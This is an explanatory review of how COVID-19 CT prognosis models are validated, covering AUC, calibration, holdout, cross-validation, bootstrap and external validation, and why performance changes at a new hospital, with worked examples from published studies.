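# External validation and internal holdout in clinical AI prognosis models: the evidence from COVID-19 CT studies

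## COVID-19 CT prognosis models and the ways of testing them

A prognosis model estimates a patient's risk of a later outcome, such as death or the need for a ventilator, whereas a diagnosis model estimates whether a condition is present now. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) put the number of COVID-19 prognosis models above 600. Some of these models use the chest computed tomography (CT) scan that many patients had when they arrived at hospital, because patients with more lung damage on the scan tend to become more seriously ill.

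Hospitals had good reason to want such forecasts. Early in the pandemic, 14% to 30% of hospitalised patients needed intensive care and 20% to 33% died, according to Lassau, Ammari and colleagues (2021) in *Integrating deep learning CT-scan model, biological and clinical variables to predict severity*. They developed their model, AI-severity, using data from two hospitals in and near Paris, Kremlin-Bicêtre and Gustave Roussy. The radiology department at Gustave Roussy then began using it to score patients from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest), according to Université Paris-Saclay's *AI for Covid-19*.

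When a third hospital considers a tool of this kind, its staff must decide whether performance figures from other hospitals' patients will hold for their own. To do that, they need to know what the figures measure and, above all, which patients the developers tested the model on.

### What the models take in and what they predict

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed machine learning papers on COVID-19 imaging that appeared up to October 2020. Eighteen of the 61 papers that passed their quality screen built prognosis models, fourteen from CT and four from chest X-rays. Some predicted death or ventilation, and others predicted admission to intensive care, length of stay or progression to severe disease. Only seven combined the image with clinical data such as basic observations, blood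 tests and existing illnesses.

Two models that predict "severity" may be predicting quite different events. Lassau and colleagues counted patients as severe if they died or needed mechanical ventilation or at least 15 litres of oxygen a minute. In *A CT-Based Radiomics Model for Prediction of Prognosis in Patients*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether the damaged area had grown or become more solid on a second scan one to two weeks after the first. Even an accurate forecast of that second kind would be of little use to a hospital planning its ventilators.

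Most of the models follow one of two designs. In the older one, software uses fixed formulas to compute radiomic features, which are numbers that describe the shape, intensity and texture of a region of the scan. A statistical procedure then selects the useful features. Duan and colleagues studied 44 patients from one hospital. Two radiologists outlined the damaged lung by hand on the slice where it was largest, and software computed 782 features from the outlined regions. A first selection step kept 30 that were related to the outcome and overlapped little with one another. A second step, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero, kept ten. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, made the final prediction.

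Radiomics studies vary widely in size. *Study on the prognosis predictive model of COVID-19 patients* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared a radiomics model, a clinical model and a combination of the two in 188 patients. Shiri and colleagues studied 14,339 patients, computed 107 features for each and tried four feature selection methods with seven kinds of classifier, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Used to Combat COVID-19*.

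The other design is deep learning, in which a neural network learns its own features from the scan. Lassau and colleagues trained a network on scans from 646 patients at Kremlin-Bicêtre, using only the scans and the patients' later outcomes, without outlines from radiologists. They then combined the network's output with age, sex, oxygen saturation, urea and platelet count to make AI-severity. Adding the scan to the clinical variables raised the AUC by only 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The gain may have been small partly because the scan and the clinical variables overlap. The team could recover a patient's sex from the network's internal features with an AUC of 0.93, and whether the patient was over 60 with an AUC of 0.88, although neither was an input to the network.

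Many models fall between the two designs. *Effective deep learning approaches for predicting COVID-19 outcomes* describes one in which a network outlines the lesions and a set of decision trees combines their volumes with clinical data. It also describes a model whose developers first trained it to predict a tumour mutation in 4,106 lung cancer patients, then applied it to COVID-19. In *A multi-center study of COVID-19 patient prognosis* (2021), a network measured the infected lung and the researchers chose the other predictors separately for each group of patients. CT measurements were in all three final models, while age, white cell count and platelet count were each in two, and oxygen saturation was in one. The best predictors therefore depended on the patients, even when the same team used the same method.

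### What the performance figures measure

Most papers lead with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. If two patients who died had predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three who survived had predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 10%, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

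The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it would still be 0.83 if every predicted risk had been half as large.

Doctors, however, have to act on a threshold: above it, say, a patient goes to a monitored bed. Imagine a test on 300 patients, of whom 60 died or needed a ventilator. The model flags 48 of those 60, and it also flags 48 of the 240 who recovered without one. Four percentages describe this result:

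- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged: 48 of 60, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged: 192 of 240, also 80%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome: 48 of 96, or 50%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who did not: 192 of 204, or 94%.

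A doctor at the bedside cares about the predictive values, which change with how common the outcome is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used at a hospital where only 30 of 300 patients have the outcome, it flags 24 of them along with 54 of the other 270, and the positive predictive value falls from 50% to 31%. For this reason, *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2021 systematic review, warns about predictive values from test sets that researchers have artificially balanced.

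Lassau and colleagues set the threshold for AI-severity so that the third of their training patients with the highest scores counted as high risk. Among 150 Kremlin-Bicêtre patients held out of training, sensitivity was 70%, specificity 75% and the negative predictive value 86%. The positive predictive value was 54%, so nearly half of the patients labelled high risk did not go on to severe disease.

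Calibration is a separate matter: do the predicted risks agree with what happens? If a model gives a group of patients a 15% risk of dying within 30 days, then about 15 in every 100 of them should die, in the example that Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use. Analysts usually summarise calibration with two numbers from a simple regression on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a risk *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

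log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 25%. To estimate the intercept *a*, also known as calibration-in-the-large, analysts fix *b* at 1. The intercept should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk overall. At an intercept of 0.5, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 29%.

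For the 150 held-out patients at Kremlin-Bicêtre, the calibration slope was 0.95 and the intercept was −0.21, both compatible with the ideal values of 1 and 0. But the confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.65 to 1.37, so the test could not have ruled out fairly serious miscalibration. Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it to assess calibration precisely, far more than this test had.

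### Which patients the test uses

Developers can calculate all these measures on very different groups of patients. Suppose that five hospitals, A to E, each contribute 200 patients to a dataset of 1,000, and that 200 of the 1,000 died or needed a ventilator. The developers can use the data in several ways, listed here starting with those where the test patients are closest to the patients used to develop the model.

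| Test | Patients who supply the fit | Patients who supply the test |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent performance | All 1,000 | The same 1,000 |
| Holdout | A random 700 | The other 300 |
| Cross-validation | A random 800, five times over | The remaining 200, different each time |
| Bootstrap | 1,000 random draws with repeats, about 500 times over | The draws themselves, then the original 1,000 |
| Temporal validation | The 700 who arrived earliest | The 300 who arrived later at the same five hospitals |
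| Internal-external validation | The 800 from four hospitals, five times over | The 200 from the hospital left out |
| External validation | All 1,000 | New patients at another hospital, F |

A model's apparent performance, measured on its development data, is nearly always better than its performance on new patients from the same source. Statisticians call this gap optimism. A sufficiently flexible model fits random patterns in its development data, and with 782 features and 44 patients, some features will correlate with the outcome by chance. Duan and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.6% on the patients used to fit their model, against 83.6% in cross-validation. For a second model, which used the change between two scans, the accuracies were 98.4% and 84.5%.

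Collins and colleagues measured how optimism depends on sample size, using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They modelled death in hospital within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. The model had an AUC of 0.815 when fitted to all the patients. When they refitted it to small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above the true value.

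A holdout avoids this overestimate of performance because the test patients are not used to fit the model. Wang and colleagues trained on 124 patients and tested on 64. The measured error rate still depends partly on chance. Alkan and colleagues give a bound: with probability 1 − δ, the error rate in *m* test patients lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)) of the true rate. For 300 patients and 95% probability, that is about 8 percentage points either way. The "true" rate here is the rate among patients from the same source as the test patients.

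This last condition is easy to overlook when the data come from several hospitals. A random split of the imaginary dataset puts about 140 patients from each of the five hospitals in the fitting set and about 60 in the test set. The test set therefore contains no scanner, admission policy or local population that is absent from the fitting set, so this is still internal validation. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, which presents the CHARMS checklist for reviewers of prediction models, describes the product of a random split as "two similar but smaller datasets differing only by chance". Collins and colleagues object to the common practice of calling the two parts independent.

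The term "validation" is also used inconsistently. Machine learning developers often split their data into three groups, with perhaps 600 patients to fit the model, 100 to choose its settings and 300 to test it, and call the second group the validation set. A score on those 100 patients is not a fair test, because the developers chose the settings that made it high. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation” in studies*, reviewed 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them "validation" meant only this tuning step, in 74 it meant testing, and in 9 it meant both. One paper they quote had split its cases at random into 400 for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an "independent test", and a doctor could easily misread both of the quoted labels.

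Cross-validation and the bootstrap make better use of scarce data. In five-fold cross-validation, the developers randomly split the 1,000 patients into five groups of 200, fit a model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and rotate until each group has been tested once. The average of the five scores estimates the performance of the final model, which they fit to all 1,000 patients. They must repeat every step of model building in each round, including feature selection. Duan and colleagues used all 44 patients to select features, so unless they also repeated the selection within each round, even the 83.6% is probably too high.

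The bootstrap estimates the optimism directly. The developers draw 1,000 patients with replacement from the original 1,000, which gives roughly 632 different people, some of them repeated. They build a model on this sample, score it on both the sample and the original patients, and take the difference. If the average AUC over 500 repetitions is 0.87 on the samples and 0.81 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.06, and a final model with an apparent AUC of 0.85 gets a corrected AUC of 0.79. In the trauma data, the bootstrap came closer to the true AUC than a 70/30 split did, and Collins and colleagues advise against random splits in most cases. They make an exception for models such as deep networks, where hundreds of refits would take too much computing, provided both parts of the split are very large.

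Resampling tests only the procedure for building the model, not the final model. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* makes this point about internal validation in general. Because the cross-validation folds and bootstrap samples all mix patients from hospitals A to E, neither method shows how the model would perform at hospital F.

Temporal validation tests a model on patients from the same hospitals but a different period. It can detect changes in treatment or in the patients who arrive, which in COVID-19 came within months. Collins and colleagues consider it awkward during model development, because a model fitted to the older patients may already be out of date, while one fitted to the newer patients can only be tested on historical ones. They find it more useful later, for checking whether a model in use is getting worse.

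Internal-external validation splits the data by hospital. With five hospitals, the developers fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. A 2024 *Tutorial* on prediction research for venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) calls the centre the natural unit for splitting such data. The spread of the results matters as well as the average. Five AUCs between 0.78 and 0.80 would be far more reassuring for use in a sixth hospital than five between 0.65 and 0.90. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, applied the method to 74,944 patients in nine regions of the United Kingdom. Collins and colleagues report that the AUC in the region left out was always between 0.75 and 0.77.

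External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a different source. For example, another hospital can run the model on its own past patients and compare the predictions with their outcomes. A single split by hospital during development also counts. Lassau and colleagues, for instance, trained their model on patients from Kremlin-Bicêtre and tested it on 135 from Gustave Roussy. Collins and colleagues prefer that developers fit the model on data from all their hospitals, check it by internal-external validation, and leave external validation to later studies, ideally by other researchers.

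### Reproducibility and transportability

This ordering rests on a distinction that Justice, Covinsky and Berlin drew in *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (1999). A model is reproducible if it performs as well in new patients from the same population as in the patients used to develop it, and transportable if it maintains that performance in a different but related population. Altman and Royston, in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model* (2000), took validation to mean evidence that a model works satisfactorily in patients other than those used to develop it. They also separated statistical validity from clinical validity, since predictions can agree with outcomes and still be of little help in treating patients.

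Holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap can only assess reproducibility. External validation may assess reproducibility or transportability, depending on how much hospital F resembles hospitals A to E. If F is a similar hospital in the same city with the same mix of patients, a good result there is close to a second holdout, and a rural hospital with older patients should not rely on it much. Collins and colleagues therefore treat reproducibility and transportability as ends of a scale and recommend comparing the patients in both datasets before interpreting the score. A model that performs worse in a new population does not always have to be rebuilt. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, note that risk equations often need some updating when they are used in a population where the disease is more or less common.

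## What a holdout score estimates and what changes at another hospital

A holdout score estimates a model's average performance in new patients from the same source as the development data. Suppose each patient has predictors *x*, such as age, oxygen saturation and the volume of damaged lung, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the patient died or needed a ventilator and 0 otherwise. The patients of hospitals A to E have a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*). A random split draws both the fitting set and the test set from this distribution, so a holdout can reveal overfitting.

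A holdout score cannot reveal a problem that affects the data from all 1,000 patients. If hospitals A to E scan every COVID-19 patient on arrival, their test patients cannot show how the model would perform at a hospital F that scans only patients who are getting worse. The same limit applies if the five hospitals share a treatment protocol or a way of recording outcomes that F does not use. Adding more patients from the same five hospitals makes the score more precise but no more informative about F.

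Researchers are often unclear about which of these quantities they want. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) proposes that they state what a score should estimate before they choose how to split the data. In a subset of 90 publications it examined, about a third of the quantities that studies directly targeted were only vaguely defined.

The total drop between a model's apparent score and its score at hospital F has two parts:

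apparent score − score at F = (apparent score − score in new patients from A to E) + (score in new patients from A to E − score at F)

The difference in the first bracket is the optimism, and internal validation can estimate it. The difference in the second bracket is the effect of moving to another hospital. To take that effect apart, statisticians write the joint distribution as a product:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*)

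P(*x*) is the case mix, and P(*y* | *x*) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with given predictors. Hospital F may differ from hospitals A to E in its case mix, in the risk for given predictors, in how its staff measure the predictors, or in how they define the outcome.

### Why one random split is a weak internal test

A single split has serious drawbacks even as a measure of optimism. Developers who hold out 300 of 1,000 patients get a worse model, because they fit it to only 700 patients, and a noisy score, because they test it on only 300.

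Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, compared ways of estimating a model's performance using GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients that included 2,851 deaths. They drew random samples of 572 to 9,165 patients and fitted a regression to each with eight predictors of death within 30 days. They estimated its performance by splitting the sample, by cross-validation and by the bootstrap, and compared these estimates with its performance on the patients outside the sample. The bootstrap gave the best estimates. Split-sample estimates were too pessimistic and varied a great deal. Cross-validation on 10% of the sample had little bias and little variability, though it did not suit every performance measure.

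Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, made a similar comparison in 16,237 heart failure patients from Ontario, 32% of whom died within a year. They used a model with ten predictors and drew a thousand samples at each of twenty sizes, from 157 patients to 3,135. For the split-sample method, they fitted the model to half of each sample and tested it on the other half. The resulting AUCs varied so much that even the apparent AUC, which overestimates performance, had a smaller mean squared error. Splitting made the estimate as poor as if the researchers had never collected the patients they withheld. The bootstrap had the smallest error, and with at least 20 deaths per predictor it was almost indistinguishable from a test on thousands of new patients.

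Both simulations used regressions with a few predictors chosen in advance. Radiomics studies also have to select their features, and Steyerberg and Bleeker found in 2003 that the bootstrap severely underestimated optimism when it omitted the selection step. Cross-validation also needs more repeats than it usually gets. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, estimates that ten-fold cross-validation must be repeated about 100 times to equal the bootstrap.

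A small test set gives a noisy estimate of a model's AUC. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg (2018) simulated tests of a model whose true AUC was 0.80. With 100 events among 333 patients, 95% of the measured AUCs fell between 0.75 and 0.85. With 500 events, the range narrowed to 0.78–0.82. Steyerberg's extreme case was a leukaemia study that fitted a model to 44 patients and tested it on ten, of whom three relapsed. In a test of that size, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 has a 15% chance of a perfect score and a 5% chance of appearing worse than guessing.

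Under the same assumptions, a holdout of 300 patients with 60 events would give an AUC between about 0.74 and 0.86. If the test at hospital F were equally small, the two AUCs could easily differ by 0.05 by chance alone. Part of any reported gap between internal and external results is therefore noise, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

A random split also lets developers cheat, perhaps unintentionally. If the test score is disappointing, they can split the data again and report a split that happens to give a better score. Collins and colleagues compare this to repeating a statistical analysis until the p-value is small enough.

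### A different mix of patients

Hospital F might send its mildest patients home without a scan and transfer its sickest straight to a specialist centre. The remaining patients would then resemble one another more than the patients at A to E do. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated at F, as it is at A to E, its AUC will be lower at F.

A worked example shows by how much. Let *z* be the log-odds of the predicted risk, and suppose that *z* has a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* among patients who had the outcome, and another with the same standard deviation among those who did not. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the AUC from an assumption of this kind. If the two means are a distance *d* apart, then the difference in *z* between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without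 it has mean *d* and standard deviation *s*√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Calibration fixes the value of *d*. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the outcome rise by *d*/*s*² for each unit of *z*, and in a calibrated model they must rise by exactly 1. The means are therefore *s*² apart, and the formula becomes:

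AUC = Φ(*s*/√2)

If *s* is 1.2 at hospitals A to E, the AUC there is Φ(0.85), or 0.80. If *s* is 0.8 at F, the AUC is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. If 20% of patients at each hospital have the outcome, the median predicted risk at A to E is 34% among patients who had the outcome and 11% among those who did not. At F the medians are 26% and 15%, so the model more often ranks a patient without the outcome above one with it. Refitting the model at F with the same predictors would not raise the AUC, because the predicted risks are already correct.

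The AUC can also go up. A hospital that admits patients with anything from a cough to respiratory failure has a wide spread of risks, which will raise the AUC of almost any model. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to work out from a published AUC how widely the risks in a population vary.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, generalized this into an argument about which performance measures should stay the same at a new hospital. In a typical prognosis model, predictors such as age and existing illnesses help cause the later outcome, so a change in case mix changes P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). Calibration depends only on P(*y* | *x*), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, provided that the new hospital has no kinds of patient that were missing from the development data.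 The AUC can change because it depends on how the predictors are distributed among patients with and without the outcome, and that distribution changes with the case mix.

In diagnosis, the outcome *y* causes the predictors, because a disease causes its symptoms. When one clinic sees more of a disease than another, P(*y*) differs, but the symptoms of people with the disease stay the same. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC should then stay the same, while calibration should fail.

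If a prognosis model's AUC and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the patients there were much like the old ones. Calibration that holds while the AUC changes is stronger evidence that the model works elsewhere, because the patients probably differed.

Van Amsterdam checked the argument against 1,170 external validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC from the original study to the external validation was about eight times as large for prognosis models as for diagnosis models (confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnosis models. The data contained no measures of calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the claim that calibration is the more stable property of prognosis models.

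CT models also may not fit the scheme well. The infection causes the shadows on a scan, and its severity also affects the later outcome. Van Amsterdam treats this kind of common cause separately, because a change in case mix can then change AUC, calibration or both. There is therefore less reason to expect stable calibration from a model that relies mostly on the scan than from one built on age and existing illnesses.

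### A different risk for the same patient

A change in P(*y* | *x*) is more serious because it makes the predicted risks wrong. One cause is treatment, since a hospital that gives an effective drug early will have fewer deaths among patients with a given scan than one that does not.

Outcomes that depend on staff decisions, most clearly admission to intensive care, are especially vulnerable to differences between hospitals. A hospital with ten empty intensive care beds may admit a patient who has half of both lungs affected and needs a good deal of oxygen, while a hospital with one bed left may keep the same patient on a ward. A model fitted to the first hospital's records reflects its bed supply and admission policy as well as the disease. Local policy may even reverse the effect of a predictor. Where doctors rarely ventilate patients over 85, being that old lowers the chance of intensive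 care while raising the chance of death.

A composite outcome partly protects against differences in treatment decisions between hospitals. Lassau and colleagues counted death, ventilation and high-flow oxygen together, so a patient who died after being refused a ventilator would still have counted as severe. But a hospital with a different threshold for giving 15 litres of oxygen per minute would record a different number of severe cases among identical patients.

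In the simplest version of such a change, the outcome becomes rarer or more common while sensitivity and specificity stay put. At a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.75, close to the internal results for AI-severity, the positive predictive value depends on the frequency as follows:

| | Outcome in 30% | Outcome in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome, of 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 210 | 70 |
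| Flagged wrongly | 175 | 225 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.55 | 0.24 |

At the second hospital, three out of four alarms are false, although the AUC is the same as before. The predicted risks are also far too high. The drop in outcome frequency from 30% to 10% lowers every patient's log-odds by 1.35, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 21%. This is the reverse of the case-mix example, where the AUC fell and the predicted risks stayed correct.

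Differences in measurement are a less obvious source of error. If the software at hospital F draws larger outlines around lesions than the software at hospitals A to E, every patient appears sicker, and the model overestimates risk for all of them. If F's measurements are merely noisier, each one carries less information about the patient's lungs, so the AUC falls and the calibration slope drops below 1.

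Several of these changes usually occur together. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) describes the use in a group of Asian countries of a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The heart restarted in 43.8% of the German cases but only 8.2% of the Asian cases, and researchers had to replace the score's constant term for the Asian data. The two registries also categorised arrest locations differently, so one of the predictors had no exact equivalent. A score later developed on the Asian data performed better.

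Within Europe, however, the difference in how often hearts restarted poorly predicted how well the German score would perform. The score was well calibrated in a study where 28% of patients' hearts restarted, but less well calibrated for some groups of patients in studies where the figures were 44% and 50%, much closer to the German one. Ning and colleagues conclude that a bad result in a very different population may be weak evidence about the model's quality, and that a good result there may be due to luck.

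### Effects that belong to one hospital

Some of what a model learns applies only at the hospitals that supplied the data. Suppose a development dataset has 1,000 patients from hospital A, of whom 100 had the outcome, and 1,000 from hospital B, of whom 300 did because B takes more serious referrals. A model given only each patient's hospital would predict a 10% risk for everyone at A and 30% for everyone at B.

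Pairing each of the 400 patients who had the outcome with each of the 1,600 who did not gives 640,000 pairs. In 270,000 of them, the patient with the outcome was at B and the other was at A, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 70,000 the hospitals are reversed and the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 300,000 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is (270,000 + 150,000)/640,000, or 0.66. A random holdout would give the same AUC and show perfect calibration. At hospital F every patient gets the same prediction, so the AUC is 0.5.

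A more realistic model can also use the patient's hospital to predict outcomes. Its developers may include a hospital code or a laboratory value that B records differently, or a network may identify B's scanner from a mark on the image. Developers can check for this by calculating the AUC separately for the patients of each development hospital. The model above, which uses only the hospital, would have an AUC of 0.5 at both A and B, so the check would reveal the problem without new data.

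Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving external prediction in new clusters with mixed-effects models*, worked out how much such effects contribute to errors at a new hospital. Their analysis concerns outcomes on a continuous scale, such as length of stay, and uses a mixed-effects model. This is a regression in which each hospital has its own deviation from the overall average, and the deviations follow a normal distribution. For a patient at a hospital outside the development data, the expected squared error is a sum of three terms:

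error = error in the estimated effects of the predictors + variance between hospitals + variance between patients

More development data can reduce the error in the estimated effects but not the variance between hospitals, because nobody can estimate hospital F's deviation without outcomes from F. The model can use hospital A's own deviation when it predicts for a patient at A, so a holdout from hospitals A to E tests the model with information that it will lack at F.

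In the simulations, the variance between patients was 1 and the variance between hospitals was usually 4, so the error would have been 5 even with perfect knowledge of the predictors' effects. The mixed-effects model's error was 5.05 when 1,000 patients were spread over 50 hospitals, and 5.45 when the same number came from only ten. Developers who want a model to work at new hospitals therefore gain more from adding another hospital than from adding another hundred patients from a hospital they already have.

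Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a mixed-effects model predicts better at new hospitals than an ordinary regression that ignores which hospital patients came from. Ignoring the hospital is common. In a review they cite, 39 of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk did so. At a new hospital, both methods can use only the average effects of the predictors, so the mixed-effects model can do better only by estimating those effects more precisely. With 200 patients in ten hospitals of equal size, it reduced the error by 1% with three predictors and by 17% with 50.

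They then tried both methods on real data, predicting the logarithm of the length of stay in intensive care from 29 variables. The data covered 53,561 stays at 206 hospitals in the eICU database. They ranked the hospitals by how far their average stay lay from the overall average, tested on the 20 furthest from it and trained on the next ten. The mixed-effects model reduced the squared error in the unseen hospitals from 0.560 to 0.532 (5%) and did better in all ten rounds of cross-validation. For new patients at the training hospitals, where it could use each hospital's own deviation, it reduced the error from 0.223 to 0.201 (10%).

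Zhang and colleagues chose the test hospitals to be extreme, so the rise in error from about 0.2 to more than 0.5 does not show how much error would increase at a typical new hospital. They also warn that the internal and external errors measure different things. Differences between hospitals accounted for 57% of the variance in log length of stay in the test set, against 3% in the whole database. Some of the test hospitals contributed as few as two stays, so their averages may have been unusual by chance. The 5% gain also comes from a stress test, with only 813 stays to train on.

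The gain may also be smaller for the yes-or-no outcomes that most COVID-19 models predict. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Bouwmeester and colleagues that compared mixed-effects logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression. The mixed-effects model ranked patients better only when it could use the estimated effect of each patient's own centre. In new centres, the two models ranked patients about equally well. In a later simulation study, mixed-effects models were better calibrated, including in new centres.

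### Telling a changed population from a wrong model

When a score falls at hospital F, its staff need to know whether their patients are harder to rank or whether the model is estimating their patients' risks incorrectly. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed three steps: compare the two groups of patients, measure the model's performance in the new group, and use the comparison to interpret that performance.

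A membership model can be used to compare the development patients with the new ones. Researchers pool the two groups and fit a regression that predicts which group each patient came from, using at least the predictors and the outcome of the original model. If the membership model has an AUC near 0.5, the groups are practically indistinguishable and the external test is close to a second holdout. A high AUC means that the populations differ, so the external test measures the original model's transportability.

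A simpler alternative compares the mean and standard deviation of the original model's log-odds in the two groups. A larger standard deviation means patients vary more in risk, so the AUC should rise. A different mean signals a group that is sicker or healthier overall.

Debray and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. They had data from three further studies:

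| | Development | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of original model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

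The model's AUC was lowest in study 1 and highest in study 3, but the other rows suggest that AUC alone is not enough to rank its performance. Patients in study 1 were nearly the same as the development patients, with a membership AUC of 0.56, so the result there mostly shows that the model is reproducible. Yet its predictions were too high, with a predicted risk of 20% corresponding to a true risk of about 13%. The predictors had much the same distribution in both groups, so clots must have been less common because of something that is not among the model's predictors.

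Study 2 had even fewer clots, but far fewer patients had an abnormal blood test, so the predicted risks were also lower and the intercept was close to 0. The case mix had changed, but the model remained correct. This counts slightly against van Amsterdam's division, because a diagnosis model is not expected to keep its calibration when the disease becomes rarer. However, several of the model's predictors, such as cancer and recent surgery, are causes of clots, and van Amsterdam concedes that sorting models by diagnosis and prognosis may be too crude.

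In study 3, the AUC was high (0.85), alongside a wider spread of risks. But the model underestimated risk, an error that the AUC does not detect. A prediction of 20% corresponded to a true risk of about 32%. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked predictors that matter in hospital patients. They recommend adjusting its intercept and slope before anyone uses it in that setting.

They also mention the case-mix-corrected AUC, which separates the two explanations for a change in AUC and which they credit to 2010 work by Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg. Researchers assume that the predicted risks for the patients at hospital F are correct. They use these risks to simulate an outcome for each patient, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the outcome in 30% of simulations, and calculate the average AUC. The result is the AUC that the model would achieve at F if only case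 mix had changed.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.79 after correction for optimism and 0.68 at hospital F, and its case-mix-corrected AUC at F is 0.72. The fall from 0.79 to 0.72 is due to the mix of patients at F, and refitting the model would not recover it. The fall from 0.72 to 0.68 is due to predictions that are wrong for F, which local data might help correct. The accuracy of this split depends on the accuracy of the predicted risks. An overfitted model spreads its predictions too widely, which inflates the case-mix-corrected AUC, so some of the fall caused by the patient mix is wrongly attributed to the model.

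Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues have since used membership scores in model development, combining them with weighted regression to correct for a difference in case mix while fitting the model (*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, 2025).

All these comparisons require some information about the development patients, whose records another hospital can rarely access. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's log-odds. With those two numbers, hospital F could at least check whether its own patients vary less in risk before attributing a lower AUC to the model. The membership model requires more than these two numbers, and its result depends heavily on which variables researchers include. For example, patients at two hospitals may be similar in age, sex and blood tests even though the hospitals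 differ in who gets a scan.

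## How often COVID-19 CT prognosis studies used each kind of validation

Of the 14 CT prognosis papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in 2020, six tested their model on patients from a different source, five used only an internal holdout, and three used only cross-validation. How well these counts represent the rest of the literature depends on how the reviewers chose the papers.

### How the reviewers chose the papers

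Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints on diagnosis or prognosis that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020, and found 2,212 records. They removed duplicates and screened titles, abstracts and full texts, which left 319 papers. A quality screen, mainly of documentation, then excluded 258 of these, about four in five.

Of the 61 remaining papers, 47 used only internal validation, 13 reported an external test, and one described its procedure too unclearly to classify. The journal version of the review, published in 2021, includes one more paper that used only internal validation, so its totals are 62 papers overall and 48 in that group.

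The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use. No paper combined a reproducible description, sound development methods and enough external validation to show that the model would work more widely.

The screen worked differently for the two kinds of model. The reviewers required each of the 254 deep learning papers to satisfy all eight items they had selected from CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, and 215 failed. The most common reasons were not explaining how the developers had chosen the final model (61% of the failures), prepared the images (58%) or trained the network (49%). External validation was not among the eight items, so this part of the screen did not directly favour papers that had it.

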